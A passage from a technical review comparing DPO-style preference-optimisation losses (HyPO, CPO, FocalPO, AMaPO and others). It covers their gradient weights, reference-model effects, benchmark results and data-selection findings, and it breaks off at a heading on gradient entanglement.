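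In the controlled comparison, HyPO had a higher ranking accuracy than DPO (60.4% against 55.9%). It also won more often when the two Llama 3 8B models competed directly on AlpacaEval 2, where the judge preferred HyPO's answer 55.9% of the time. With 805 prompts, the 95% margin of error is about 3.4 points, so the advantage is probably real for this pair of models. The next table shows how AlpacaEval 2 win rates against GPT-4 Turbo changed as further components were added.

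| Method, Llama 3 8B Base | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3% | 21.9% |
| DPO plus a supervised loss on y_w | 26.1% | 21.9% |
| HyPO, clip only | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| HyPO with a target margin | 29.3% | 27.1% |
| HyPO with a SimPO-trained reference | 33.2% | 32.5% |
| HyPO with both | 34.7% | 33.6% |
| SimPO | 30.7% | 26.2% |

The version with both additions beat every other method in the comparison on AlpacaEval 2 and on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user prompts. Its average relative improvement was 41.2% over DPO and 15.1% over SimPO. But the clip accounts for only 4.5 of the 10.4 points by which the full method beats DPO on the table's length-controlled win rate. On its own, the clip trails SimPO by 1.9 points on that measure and leads it by 2.3 points on the raw win rate.

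The largest further gain came from using a SimPO-trained model as the reference. This requires an additional training run, so the training times that Yuan and colleagues report for DPO and HyPO (about seven hours each) apply only to the basic version. They did not run ordinary DPO with the same improved reference, so the clip's contribution to the full method remains unknown.

The size of the basic gain is also a little surprising. The controlled comparison used β = 0.01. With that setting, a pair with Δref = −20 starts with a weight of 0.55 under HyPO and 0.50 under DPO, and even at Δref = −100 the clip raises the starting weight only to 0.73. Small differences in weight can add up over thousands of updates to shared parameters, but the single-pair argument about exponentially long flip times can't explain much of the result.

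HyPO does not guarantee that the majority's preference wins, because it treats conflicting labels on the same pair differently. Suppose the reference model misranks a pair and training has just brought Δθ to zero. A label for y_w has a weight of 1/2, since the loss clips the reference. For a label favouring y_l, however, the reference model already has the labelled order, so the loss leaves the reference in place and the weight is σ(u). Δθ continues upwards only if

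α/2 > (1 − α) σ(u).

With β = 0.1, a reference error of 20 requires 64% agreement and an error of 50 requires 67%. The requirement never exceeds two thirds, however large the error. DPO requires 88% and 99.3% for the same two pairs, and the reference-free logistic loss requires just over 50%.

### Constrained preference optimisation

In May 2026 Yang and colleagues proposed two losses designed to make the model rank y_w above y_l. The first, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), starts from the RLHF objective and adds a reward for ranking the pairs in the dataset correctly. (Contrastive Preference Optimization, an unrelated method, has the same abbreviation.) The new objective is

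average reward − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) + λ · average Δθ.

The letter λ stands here for the strength of the new term. From the condition that the derivative is zero at an optimum, Yang and colleagues derive the loss

CPO loss = −log σ( β(Δθ − Δref) − λ[ 1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x) ] ).

This is DPO with a separate target margin for each pair. A larger target margin raises the pair's gradient weight and keeps it from becoming small before the model ranks the pair correctly.

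The derivation has a gap at the first step because the objective has no maximum. The new term includes −λ log π_θ(y_l|x), which grows without limit as the probability of y_l approaches zero, while the KL penalty stays finite. Yang and colleagues describe the objective as strictly concave with a unique optimum, but the term in y_l is convex, and setting the derivative to zero finds a stationary point at best. The loss is still usable as a form of DPO with a target margin, but without the guarantee that an optimal policy would provide.

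The margin raises a practical problem because it uses the reciprocals of whole-response probabilities, which are enormous. A response of 200 tokens with an average log-probability of −1 per token has 1/π_ref = e^200, or about 7 × 10^86. The paper's algorithm uses these reciprocals directly and multiplies them by a strength of 0.25 in the main experiments. The result is far beyond the largest number that the usual 32-bit format can hold, about 3 × 10^38. Even with higher precision, every pair would have a weight of 1 throughout training, so the loss would keep pushing the two responses apart at full strength.

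Two smaller readings are possible. One uses the per-token average probability, e^(−1) in this example. The other follows the paper's proof that CPO resembles a hinge loss, which replaces the sum of the reciprocals with 2. That would require both responses to have a probability of 1. Two different responses share a total probability of at most 1, so the true sum is never below 4. The choice makes a large difference to the margin:

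| Reading of 1/π_ref | Target margin at λ = 0.25 | Flip time, u = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response, 200 tokens | about 3.6 × 10^86 | 5 |
| Per-token average | 1.36 | 43 |
| Sum of reciprocals set to 2 | 0.5 | 94 |

The experiments probably used one of the smaller values. Yang and colleagues found that the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was about 26% at strengths of 0.10 and 0.15, 32.6% at 0.20 and 34.0% at 0.25. If the margins had been extremely large, every setting would have produced a weight of 1, and the win rate should not have varied this way. In an appendix, they also recommend a constant margin as the most practical form, but they estimate that constant by averaging the same reciprocals over the dataset.

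The reading also determines whether the paper's guarantee applies. Yang and colleagues prove that Δθ is positive on every pair at the CPO optimum if the strength exceeds a threshold. With whole-response reciprocals, almost any positive strength exceeds that threshold. With a constant margin of 0.5 and β = 0.1, the optimum corrects reference errors only up to 5 larger than those ordinary DPO corrects, which leaves many pairs in the wrong order. By contrast, their bound on the approximation error assumes that the strength is below a small fraction of the lowest reference probability, which for a 200-token response means below 10^−88.

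CPO did well in the main experiment, which trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on a version of UltraFeedback. The Arena-Hard win rates below have 90% confidence intervals.

| Method | Arena-Hard win rate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 19.2% | 17.8–20.7% |
| SLiC | 22.9% | 21.5–24.5% |
| IPO | 26.9% | 25.3–28.5% |
| DPO | 28.9% | 27.2–30.4% |
| SimPO | 30.0% | 27.3–32.3% |
| CPO | 32.6% | 30.7–35.0% |

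CPO's interval lies just above DPO's but overlaps with SimPO's. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled scores of DPO, SimPO and CPO were 25.1%, 25.9% and 26.6%, which are too close to distinguish with 805 prompts. SLiC came well below DPO even though its hinge has the shortest flip time. It also trailed DPO on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 in all four of Yuan and colleagues' main settings. How fast a loss corrects a single pair therefore does not predict its win rate.

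CPO's advantage was much larger when the reference model was bad. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then trained it with DPO or CPO on the remaining pairs. DPO reached length-controlled win rates of 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%, and CPO reached 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%. They also tracked the share of pairs that had improved on the reference but were still misranked. This share rose early in training under both losses, then fell rapidly under CPO, while under DPO many pairs remained just below a tie. These results are good evidence that a target margin helps when the reference is poor, but without a DPO run that used a constant target margin, they don't show whether the per-pair margins matter.

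### The explicit version is HyPO's loss

The second loss, E-CPOC, comes from a stricter problem, which is to maximise the ordinary RLHF objective while requiring Δθ ≥ γ on every pair. Unlike the first objective, this one has a proper optimum. Yang and colleagues derive the loss

−log σ( β(Δθ − Δref − Φ) ), with Φ = (1/κ) log( 1 + e^(κ(γ − Δref)) ),

where κ controls how sharply the correction Φ switches on. Three steps show what it does:

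1. As κ grows, Φ approaches max(0, γ − Δref).
2. Adding Δref gives max(Δref, γ), so the loss approaches −log σ( β(Δθ − max(Δref, γ)) ).
3. With γ = 0, this is the HyPO loss.

The match holds for any κ, not just in the limit. Because log(1 + e^z) = z + log(1 + e^(−z)), the sum Δref + Φ equals γ + (1/κ) log( 1 + e^(κ(Δref − γ)) ), which is the smooth version that Yuan and colleagues had already published. One group derived the loss by removing a misleading reference, and the other by solving a constrained optimisation problem.

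Yang and colleagues present no results for E-CPOC under that name, which they list as a limitation, but they did test a baseline that clips Δref at zero before applying DPO. This is the same loss with γ = 0 and a sharp corner. It reached a length-controlled win rate of 23.9%, against 34.0% for CPO. This does not necessarily conflict with HyPO's success, because the clip could improve on DPO and still score below CPO. The test includes no DPO run, and DPO's score of 25.1% in the main results is not comparable because it came from an older judge.

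According to the theory behind E-CPOC, Δθ exceeds γ at the optimum for any positive γ. But the proof uses a fixed correction, set by the response the majority prefers. In a real dataset, each label determines which response is y_w, so a dissenting label gets its own value of Δref. The two-thirds requirement derived for HyPO then applies when γ is close to zero, and a pair with 60% agreement and a large reference error can stay misranked.

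### What the reference protects

The usual argument for keeping the reference is that it holds the trained model near one that already writes well. A preference dataset covers few responses, and a model that moves far from the reference to fit it may lose abilities that the dataset doesn't test. The reference model can also be right when a label is wrong, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO may amplify such labelling errors.

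When raters disagree, the reference preserves some of what the model learned before preference training. The table shows where Δθ settles with 70% agreement and β = 0.1.

| Δref | DPO | HyPO | Reference-free logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | −11.5 | +4.3 | +8.5 |
| +20 | +28.5 | +24.3 | +8.5 |

Without a reference, the correctly ranked pair loses more than half of its lead, because the loss fits the votes regardless of how the model initially scored the pair. DPO and HyPO both keep that lead. This helps if the model learned something useful in earlier training, but under DPO the same mechanism also preserves the error on the first pair.

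With one label per pair, the protection is weaker, because the reference slows movement but doesn't limit it. At β = 0.1, DPO's weight falls to 0.12 once Δθ has risen by 20, for every pair. The reference-free logistic loss reaches that weight at Δθ = +20, so Δθ has to rise by 70 for a pair that starts at −50 and not at all for one that starts at +20. For each pair, HyPO requires the larger of these two rises before its weight falls to 0.12. It therefore restrains movement less than either of the losses it combines, although Yuan and colleagues say it preserves stability on pairs that the reference ranks correctly.

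*C2-DPO*, a paper on controlling changes in response probabilities, shows that the DPO loss also follows from a problem whose KL penalty against the reference model applies only to the responses in the dataset, whereas the RLHF penalty covers the whole distribution. It also proves that both y_w and y_l tend to lose probability at the optimum of this narrower problem. The lost probability has to go to responses outside the dataset, which the narrower penalty does not cover.

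Direct evidence that removing the reference causes harm is thin. Yuan and colleagues write that it "markedly reduces the robustness" of training, but they cite earlier work for this and do not test it. In their own results, SimPO beat DPO on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 in all seven settings. They also measured average scores on six standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness and mathematics, which would show a general loss of ability:

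| Starting model | Before | DPO | SimPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Base | 52.4% | 55.0% | 54.5% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 59.8% | 59.7% | 60.1% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3 8B Base | 56.9% | 60.0% | 59.3% | 60.8% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 61.6% | 63.3% | 61.4% | 62.8% |

SimPO scores slightly below DPO in three of the four rows, by at most two points. The clearest decline is on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, where Llama 3 8B Instruct fell from 74.8% to 73.5% with DPO, 71.3% with SimPO and 70.3% with HyPO. This order is consistent with the idea that a weaker restraint reduces accuracy more, but with Mistral 7B Base, SimPO scored higher than DPO, at 35.0% against 31.5%.

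These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the reference, because SimPO also differs from DPO in its length normalisation, target margin and β. A cleaner test would be to train DPO and the reference-free logistic loss with the same settings and several random seeds, then raise the learning rate or the number of passes until one of them deteriorates. Yuan and colleagues trained every run for a single pass with a small learning rate, which limits drift whether or not the loss has a reference.

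Trust Region DPO (TR-DPO) also keeps a reference, but moves it towards the current model during training. In the simplest case, the current model replaces the reference, which returns every reward margin to zero and every weight to 1/2, even on pairs that are still misranked. If this happened each time a pair's margin reached 1, a pair with u = 5 would flip after 5e, or 13.6 units, compared with 152 under ordinary DPO. In experiments by Yuan and colleagues, TR-DPO scored 31.8% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 with Llama 3 8B Base and 46.7% with the Instruct model, both about a percentage point above SimPO. On the two Mistral models, it scored about two points below SimPO. Because the updated reference no longer ties the model to its starting point, TR-DPO also gives up part of the protection that a fixed reference provides.

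## Whether to spend updates on wrong pairs or right ones

DPO rarely corrects a misranked pair, and two methods from 2025 address this in opposite ways. FocalPO, by Liu and colleagues, shrinks the updates on pairs it scores as wrong, since training mostly fails to correct them. AMaPO, by Deng and colleagues, enlarges the updates on pairs it scores as wrong and shrinks them on correct ones. The two methods use different scores to classify pairs as wrong, so their conflict is partly a difference in definition.

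### FocalPO's loss and gradient weight

FocalPO adapts focal loss, a method from object detection that multiplies an example's loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the model gives to the right answer. This makes training concentrate on hard examples. Liu and colleagues wanted the reverse. They take p = σ(reward margin), the probability that DPO's implicit reward assigns to the recorded preference, and use

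FocalPO loss = −p^γ log p.

Here γ is an exponent, not a target margin. Setting it to 0 gives DPO, and the main experiments use 0.05. The gradient weight follows in three steps:

1. The derivative of p^γ log p with respect to p is p^(γ−1) (1 + γ log p).
2. The derivative of p with respect to the reward margin is p(1 − p).
3. Their product is the weight, p^γ (1 − p)(1 + γ log p).

DPO's weight is 1 − p. FocalPO multiplies this by p^γ (1 + γ log p), which is close to 1 when p is high and falls as p falls. The table compares the two weights, and its last column shows a reversed loss, −(1 − p) log p, which Liu and colleagues tested as a contrast. The reversed loss has a weight of (1 − p)(1 − p − p log p).

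| Reward margin | DPO | FocalPO, γ = 0.05 | Reversed, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 1.04 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| +2 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Liu and colleagues describe FocalPO's weight as a bell-shaped curve that is highest for reward margins near zero, but at γ = 0.05 the peak is at about −2.2. A wrong pair gets less weight than a pair at zero only if its margin is below about −7. FocalPO therefore still gives most wrong pairs larger updates than correct ones, though the difference is smaller than under DPO.

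A much larger exponent γ would make training push some pairs further in the wrong direction. This happens when p is below e^(−1/γ), because the weight turns negative. At γ = 0.05 the weight is negative only for margins below about −20, but at γ = 1 it would be negative for any margin below −0.54.

FocalPO also changes the reward margin at which training settles when raters disagree. Once the majority's preferred response has the higher reward, every dissenting label has a negative reward margin, so the loss gives it less weight. With 70% agreement, the margin at the minimum rises from 0.85 to 0.94. At β = 0.1, Δθ settles 9.4 above its reference value instead of 8.5.

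### What FocalPO's experiments show

Liu and colleagues trained Mistral 7B Base on UltraFeedback, and Llama 3 8B Instruct on pairs of its own responses ranked by a reward model.

| Model and method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, DPO | 48.2% | 47.5% | 33.1% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, SimPO | 53.7% | 47.5% | 33.8% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, FocalPO | 54.7% | 49.8% | 34.6% |
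| Mistral 7B Base, DPO | 20.6% | 18.6% | 16.4% |
| Mistral 7B Base, SimPO | 21.5% | 21.4% | 17.0% |
| Mistral 7B Base, FocalPO | 22.5% | 20.1% | 17.1% |

FocalPO's 6.5-point length-controlled gain over DPO on Llama is probably real for these two models. Its other gains over DPO are between 0.7 and 2.3 points, and those on AlpacaEval 2 are hard to tell from noise with 805 prompts. Its lead over SimPO is at most 2.3 points, and SimPO has the higher raw win rate on Mistral.

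The Mistral run used β = 0.01, which makes FocalPO's change to the loss very small. Even if Δθ ranges from −50 to 50, the reward margin stays between −0.5 and 0.5, and FocalPO's factor varies only from 0.91 to 0.95.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the direction of the shift matters by comparing DPO with FocalPO and with the reversed loss. FocalPO did better than DPO and the reversed loss did worse, which they take as support for concentrating on correct pairs. But the two shifts differ greatly in size. DPO gives a pair at a margin of −2 about 7.4 times the weight of one at +2. FocalPO lowers this ratio to 6.0, while the reversed loss raises it to 36. A shift towards wrong pairs as slight as FocalPO's shift towards correct ones might also have beaten DPO.

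The reversed loss also doesn't favour the pairs that the model itself misranks. When a misranked pair is trained alone, its reward margin is positive the whole time before its ranking flips, so the reversed loss treats it as correct and shrinks its updates. In the single-pair calculation with βc = 2, the ranking takes 8.4 units of time to flip under DPO, 8.6 under FocalPO and 22 under the reversed loss. The reversed loss was meant to emphasise wrong pairs, but it is the slowest of the three at correcting a misranked one, so its poor result isn't evidence against correcting misranked pairs faster.

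### AMaPO's four cases

Deng and colleagues start from a general form in which each pair has a score s and a target margin g, and the gradient weight is σ(g − s). For DPO, s is βΔθ and g is βΔref, so in their terms the reference model sets the target. For SimPO, s is the per-token score and g is the constant target margin. The weight is above 1/2 when the score is below the target and at most 1/2 otherwise, which gives four cases:

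| Case | Current order | Score and target | Weight | Verdict of Deng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | s ≥ g | at most 1/2 | ideal |
| 2 | right | s < g | above 1/2 | overfitting |
| 3 | wrong | s ≥ g | at most 1/2 | underfitting |
| 4 | wrong | s < g | above 1/2 | ideal |

DPO can produce all four cases. In the earlier examples at β = 0.1, the pair with Δref = −20 and Δθ = −12 is in case 3 (premature satisfaction). The pair with Δref = +20 and Δθ = +12 is in case 2. SimPO can't produce case 3, because its target is positive and a wrong pair's score is never positive. Deng and colleagues object that SimPO can still produce case 2, since it requires the same lead from every pair.

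"Overfitting" and "underfitting" here refer to the size of an update. A large update on a correctly ranked pair may be wasteful, but it doesn't by itself make the model worse on new data. The table is also based on the assumption that a wrongly ranked pair should get a large update, which Liu and colleagues dispute.

### The adaptive margin in numbers

AMaPO keeps SimPO's score but calculates a new target for each pair in every training batch:

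1. Calculate each pair's score s, and the mean μ and standard deviation of the scores in the batch.
2. Calculate z = (μ − s) / standard deviation, which is positive for pairs below the mean.
3. Set t = max(zμ, 0).
4. Set the target margin to βe^t if t is positive and to 0 otherwise.
5. Use the loss −log σ(s − target), treating the target as a fixed number when differentiating.

Ideally the target would be the lead that a perfect reward function would assign to the pair. This is unknown, so Deng and colleagues use the batch mean in its place. Take four pairs with β = 2 and a mean score of 0.5:

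| Score s | z | t | Target margin | AMaPO weight | SimPO weight, g = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 1.40 | 0.70 | 4.03 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| 0.3 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 2.20 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | −0.19 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| 2.0 | −1.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.27 |

The second pair is in the right order, but AMaPO gives it a larger update than SimPO does because its score is below the batch mean. Deng and colleagues write that correctly ranked pairs get a zero margin, but the formula gives a zero margin to pairs that score above the batch mean. The target also jumps at the mean. With the mean and standard deviation held fixed, a pair scoring 0.49 gets a weight of 0.82, and a pair scoring 0.51 gets 0.38.

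The published formula also goes wrong when the mean is negative, because step 3 multiplies z by μ, reversing its sign. If every score in the table had the opposite sign, the best-ranked pair, at +1.0, would get a target of 4.03 and a weight of 0.95, while the worst, at −2.0, would get a target of 0 and a weight of 0.88. This may matter early in training, when a model can misrank about half the pairs and some batches may have a negative mean.

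### AMaPO's results

Deng and colleagues compared AMaPO with DPO, SimPO and several other methods, including α-DPO, a 2024 variant of SimPO. The table gives average accuracy on RM-Bench and length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Starting model | Measure | DPO | SimPO | α-DPO | AMaPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Base | RM-Bench | 55.8% | 56.5% | 58.4% | 58.1% |
| | AlpacaEval 2 | 15.1% | 21.5% | 17.2% | 24.3% |
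| Llama 3 8B Base | RM-Bench | 54.6% | 56.9% | 58.2% | 58.6% |
| | AlpacaEval 2 | 18.2% | 22.0% | 21.7% | 26.4% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | RM-Bench | 53.2% | 54.9% | 55.2% | 55.5% |
| | AlpacaEval 2 | 26.8% | 32.1% | 34.2% | 34.5% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | RM-Bench | 53.4% | 55.7% | 55.0% | 56.5% |
| | AlpacaEval 2 | 40.3% | 44.7% | 46.6% | 46.1% |

AMaPO scores 0.6 to 1.7 points higher than SimPO on RM-Bench and 1.4 to 4.4 points higher on AlpacaEval 2. Its raw win rates are closer to SimPO's, ranging from 0.2 points below to 1.1 points above. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, where the worse response has the better style, AMaPO still ranks only 16% to 25% of pairs correctly.

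Deng and colleagues also measured ranking accuracy on four sets of UltraFeedback pairs. On pairs like those in training, AMaPO and SimPO were within 1.5 points of each other. The other three sets had new prompts, responses from new models, or both:

| Starting model | Method | New prompts | New response models | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Base | SimPO | 91.1% | 76.1% | 75.9% |
| | AMaPO | 92.5% | 83.6% | 83.0% |
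| Llama 3 8B Base | SimPO | 91.1% | 78.6% | 76.3% |
| | AMaPO | 91.4% | 77.9% | 76.9% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | SimPO | 95.2% | 86.3% | 85.6% |
| | AMaPO | 94.9% | 91.7% | 90.9% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | SimPO | 95.7% | 93.5% | 93.2% |
| | AMaPO | 96.5% | 94.2% | 94.3% |

DPO scored at least seven points below AMaPO on all three sets, though these scores may favour SimPO and AMaPO if Deng and colleagues used the per-token score for those two methods. AMaPO clearly beat SimPO only with the Mistral models on responses from new models, where it led by five to eight points. On Llama the two methods were never more than 1.2 points apart, and SimPO was ahead in four of the 16 comparisons across all four sets. This is good evidence that AMaPO generalises better for Mistral, but not that a fixed target margin harms generalisation across models.

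### When cutting the weight of correct pairs hurts

The most direct test of AMaPO's central idea is to remove the zero margin, so that pairs above the batch average also get a positive target. On Llama 3 8B Base, this lowered the length-controlled win rate from 26.3% to 22.3%, as Deng and colleagues would expect. But the raw win rate barely changed, from 21.4% to 21.1%, while the average response length rose from 1,592 to 1,918. Much of the zero margin's benefit on this model may therefore come from shorter answers.

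On Llama 3 8B Instruct, removing the zero margin raised the length-controlled win rate from 46.1% to 48.6% and the raw win rate from 41.3% to 45.0%, with little change in length. Two other simplified versions also beat the full method on both win rates. On MT-Bench, another benchmark scored by a language model, the full version did better, scoring 7.2 out of ten against 6.7. The AlpacaEval results suggest that continuing to train on correctly ranked pairs can help, a finding closer to the position of Liu and colleagues.

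An experiment with batch size supports the same conclusion. Deng and colleagues calculated the batch mean over 16, 32 or 64 pairs, keeping the number of training steps constant. As the batch grew, accuracy on the hardest part of RM-Bench rose from 24.5% to 25.4% and then 25.8%, while the length-controlled win rate fell from 27.9% to 26.4% and then 22.1%. They suggest that enlarging the updates on hard pairs too much over-concentrates the model's probabilities and worsens its answers. AMaPO also scored below SimPO on MATH, a set of competition problems, with all four starting models. They suggest that a positive margin on correctly ranked pairs may help there.

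### The two methods sort pairs differently

Every reward margin starts at zero, so FocalPO at first multiplies every DPO weight by 0.93 and doesn't favour any pair. AMaPO's score depends on the model's current likelihoods, so it gives different pairs different targets from the first batch.

The two methods still differ later in training. The table uses four earlier examples at β = 0.1 and assumes that the two responses in each pair are equally long, so AMaPO's score has the same sign as Δθ. The changes shown are those each method is meant to make, relative to DPO for FocalPO and to SimPO for AMaPO.

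| Δref | Δθ | Reward margin | FocalPO | AMaPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | −25 | −0.5 | wrong, cuts weight | wrong, raises weight |
| −20 | −12 | +0.8 | right, nearly unchanged | wrong, raises weight |
| −20 | +3 | +2.3 | right, nearly unchanged | right, cuts weight |
| +20 | +12 | −0.8 | wrong, cuts weight | right, cuts weight |

The two methods make the same change on the last pair, but for opposite reasons. They conflict only on the first pair, which the model ranks wrongly and has made worse since training began.

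Liu and colleagues say that the target margin in SimPO reduces the emphasis on wrong pairs, while Deng and colleagues say that a margin strengthens the updates on them. This disagreement, too, is partly about wording. Both claims are right, because a margin can increase a wrong pair's weight while reducing it relative to a correct pair's. Adding a target margin of 1 to DPO raises the weight at a reward margin of −1 from 0.73 to 0.88 and the weight at +1 from 0.27 to 0.50, so the wrong pair's weight falls from 2.7 times the correct pair's to 1.8 times.

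Researchers still disagree about whether to strengthen or weaken the updates on pairs that both scores order wrongly, and whether to keep updating on pairs that both already order correctly. On the second question, the results of AMaPO's own experiments differ between models.

### Comparisons under one setup

No direct comparison of FocalPO and AMaPO seems to have appeared by December 2026. Deng and colleagues cite FocalPO but leave it out of their experiments. In an appendix, they say they can't draw a firm conclusion about FocalPO from their analysis, because its weight doesn't change steadily in one direction.

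Comparing the two papers' win rates is a poor substitute. Both groups trained Mistral 7B Base on UltraFeedback, but DPO's length-controlled win rate was 20.6% in one paper and 15.1% in the other. This 5.5-point difference is larger than either method's lead over SimPO. Deng and colleagues may also have reused some baselines instead of running them again, since their DPO scores for Llama 3 8B Instruct match to the decimal those that Meng and colleagues published in 2024.

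The closest available comparison may be between AMaPO and α-DPO, in AMaPO's results. α-DPO's target margin grows with the pair's reward margin, so it shifts weight towards pairs that are right by FocalPO's definition. AMaPO's win rate was much higher than α-DPO's on the two Base models and about the same on the two Instruct models. But α-DPO's shift was slight, because its strength setting was at most 0.2, and AMaPO differs from it in several other ways.

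*DynamicFocalPO* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces FocalPO's fixed factor with one that changes during training, favouring correctly ranked pairs first and gradually bringing in harder ones. It beat both DPO and FocalPO on the two models and two benchmarks that Liu and colleagues had used, which suggests that which pairs to emphasise may depend on the stage of training.

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach in *Omni-DPO* and multiplied the DPO loss by (1 − p)^γ, the same factor as in the reversed loss, but training became unstable. They attribute this to the reference model, because the factor requires a bigger lead than the reference model's even when that lead is already large. Their stabilised factor normalises for length and sets the same requirement for every pair. A second factor gives more weight to pairs with a larger quality gap. The version published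 in 2026, *Uni-DPO*, keeps both factors. If their diagnosis is right, the reversed loss may have done badly because of how it sorted pairs rather than because it emphasised wrong ones.

### Difficulty and the quality gap

Data selection raises a similar question, since dropping a pair is the same as giving it zero weight. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models with DPO on half of a dataset and measured the loss on the other half. Pairs with a high loss have a low or negative reward margin, so this sorts pairs much as FocalPO does. Across four starting models and two datasets, training without the hardest pairs (those with the highest loss) gave better responses than training on all pairs. Mislabelling didn't seem to be the main reason, because reversing the labels of the hardest 40% did not help.

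In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead sorted UltraFeedback pairs by the gap between the two responses' ratings. They trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each of three difficulty levels, and the pairs with the widest gaps gave the highest win rates. When they tried Gao and colleagues' selection method on the same model, it raised DPO's raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 16.8% to 30.4% but lowered the length-controlled rate from 9.4% to 8.9%. On the Instruct model, it cut the length-controlled rate from 19.5% to 3.3%.

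Pang and colleagues' method, MixDPO, uses DPO on pairs with wider gaps, then supervised training on the preferred responses from the remaining pairs. It reached a length-controlled win rate of 14.4% on Llama 3 8B Base, but scored below DPO on Arena-Hard, at 16.6% against 20.4%. Hard pairs may therefore contain useful examples of good answers even when the model learns little from comparing the two responses.

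*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) gives the opposite advice, to choose pairs with small reward margins because they have the largest gradients. But its argument assumes that no margin is negative, so it does not cover the pairs that FocalPO counts as wrong.

This advice conflicts partly because "hard" can mean a small quality gap or a poor score from the model, and the two are nearly unrelated. Peng and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.07 between the quality gap and the reward margin. *Less is More* (2025) also reports a weak correlation, although the reward margins from models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters agreed closely.

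*Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) gives an example of why the quality gap matters. One pair has a reward gap of 10, and the model ranks it correctly by 0.01 in log-probability. Another has a reward gap of 0.01, and the model misranks it by 50. With a reference-free logistic loss and a coefficient of 0.05, the weights are 0.50 and 0.92, so most of the update goes to the pair whose order hardly matters. The paper instead weights each pair by its reward gap. In *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) select pairs for which the model's reward margin falls furthest short of a target based on the quality gap. This beat selection by either measure alone across several models and losses.

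### An experiment that would decide it

A fair test would vary only the weight given to pairs that both scores rank wrongly. Researchers could train the same model with DPO three times, multiplying that weight by 1/2, 1 or 2. They would rescale the weights in each batch to keep their total constant, so that the runs do not also differ in effective learning rate. If halving the weight produced the best responses, Liu and colleagues would be right about these pairs, on which the methods truly conflict; if doubling it did, Deng and colleagues would be.

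Repeating the test on pairs that are wrong by either the reward margin or the model's own ranking, but not both, would show which is the better guide. The pairs in each group should have similar quality gaps, or the test would partly measure the effect of the gap. The test would also need several seeds, a count of corrected and newly misranked pairs for each run, and more prompts than AlpacaEval 2's 805, because most of the differences in this debate are only one or two points.

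The answer may also depend on the size of the model. When Gao and colleagues ordered the pairs from easy to hard, a 3-billion-parameter model did best when trained on the easiest 64%, and a 14-billion-parameter model did best with the easiest 81%. A large model might therefore benefit from extra weight on pairs that a small one should leave out.

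## How updates to shared parameters change the picture

The isolated-pair flip times are calculated as if each pair had its own parameters. In a language model, all responses to all prompts depend on the same parameters, so a step that raises the probability of y_w also changes the probability of y_l, and an update on one pair changes the probabilities of responses in other pairs. Training can therefore put a pair in the right order while making its preferred response less likely, and it can reverse a pair that the model used to rank correctly.

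### Two responses, one set of parameters

Let g_w be the gradient of log π_θ(y_w|x) and g_l the gradient of log π_θ(y_l|x). A DPO update on the pair moves the parameters by C(g_w − g_l), where C is the learning rate times β times the gradient weight. For a small step, each log-probability changes by the inner product of its own gradient with that movement. (An inner product, written ⟨u, v⟩, multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large and positive when long vectors point in similar directions.) This gives

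change in log π_θ(y_w|x) ≈ C( ‖g_w‖² − ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ )

change in log π_θ(y_l|x) ≈ C( ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ − ‖g_l‖² ).

Subtracting the second line from the first gives C‖g_w − g_l‖², which is never negative, so the step never lowers Δθ. But y_w loses probability whenever the inner product of g_w and g_l exceeds ‖g_w‖². The table gives three examples, with changes in units of C.

| ‖g_w‖² | ‖g_l‖² | ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ | Change in log π_θ(y_w) | Change in log π_θ(y_l) | Change in Δθ |
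|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 2 | +2 | −7 | +9 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 | +3 |

In the second row both responses lose probability, and Δθ rises only because y_l falls faster. In the third row both gain probability. When a pair is trained alone, y_w can't fall while y_l rises, because the inner product of two vectors can't exceed both of their squared lengths.

Overlap between the gradients also slows the flip. The quantity a in the single-pair calculation is ‖g_w − g_l‖², and flip time is proportional to 1/a. The gradients in the first two rows have the same lengths, but a is 9 in the first row and 3 in the second, so the second pair takes three times as long to flip for the same reference error.

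### Gradient entanglement

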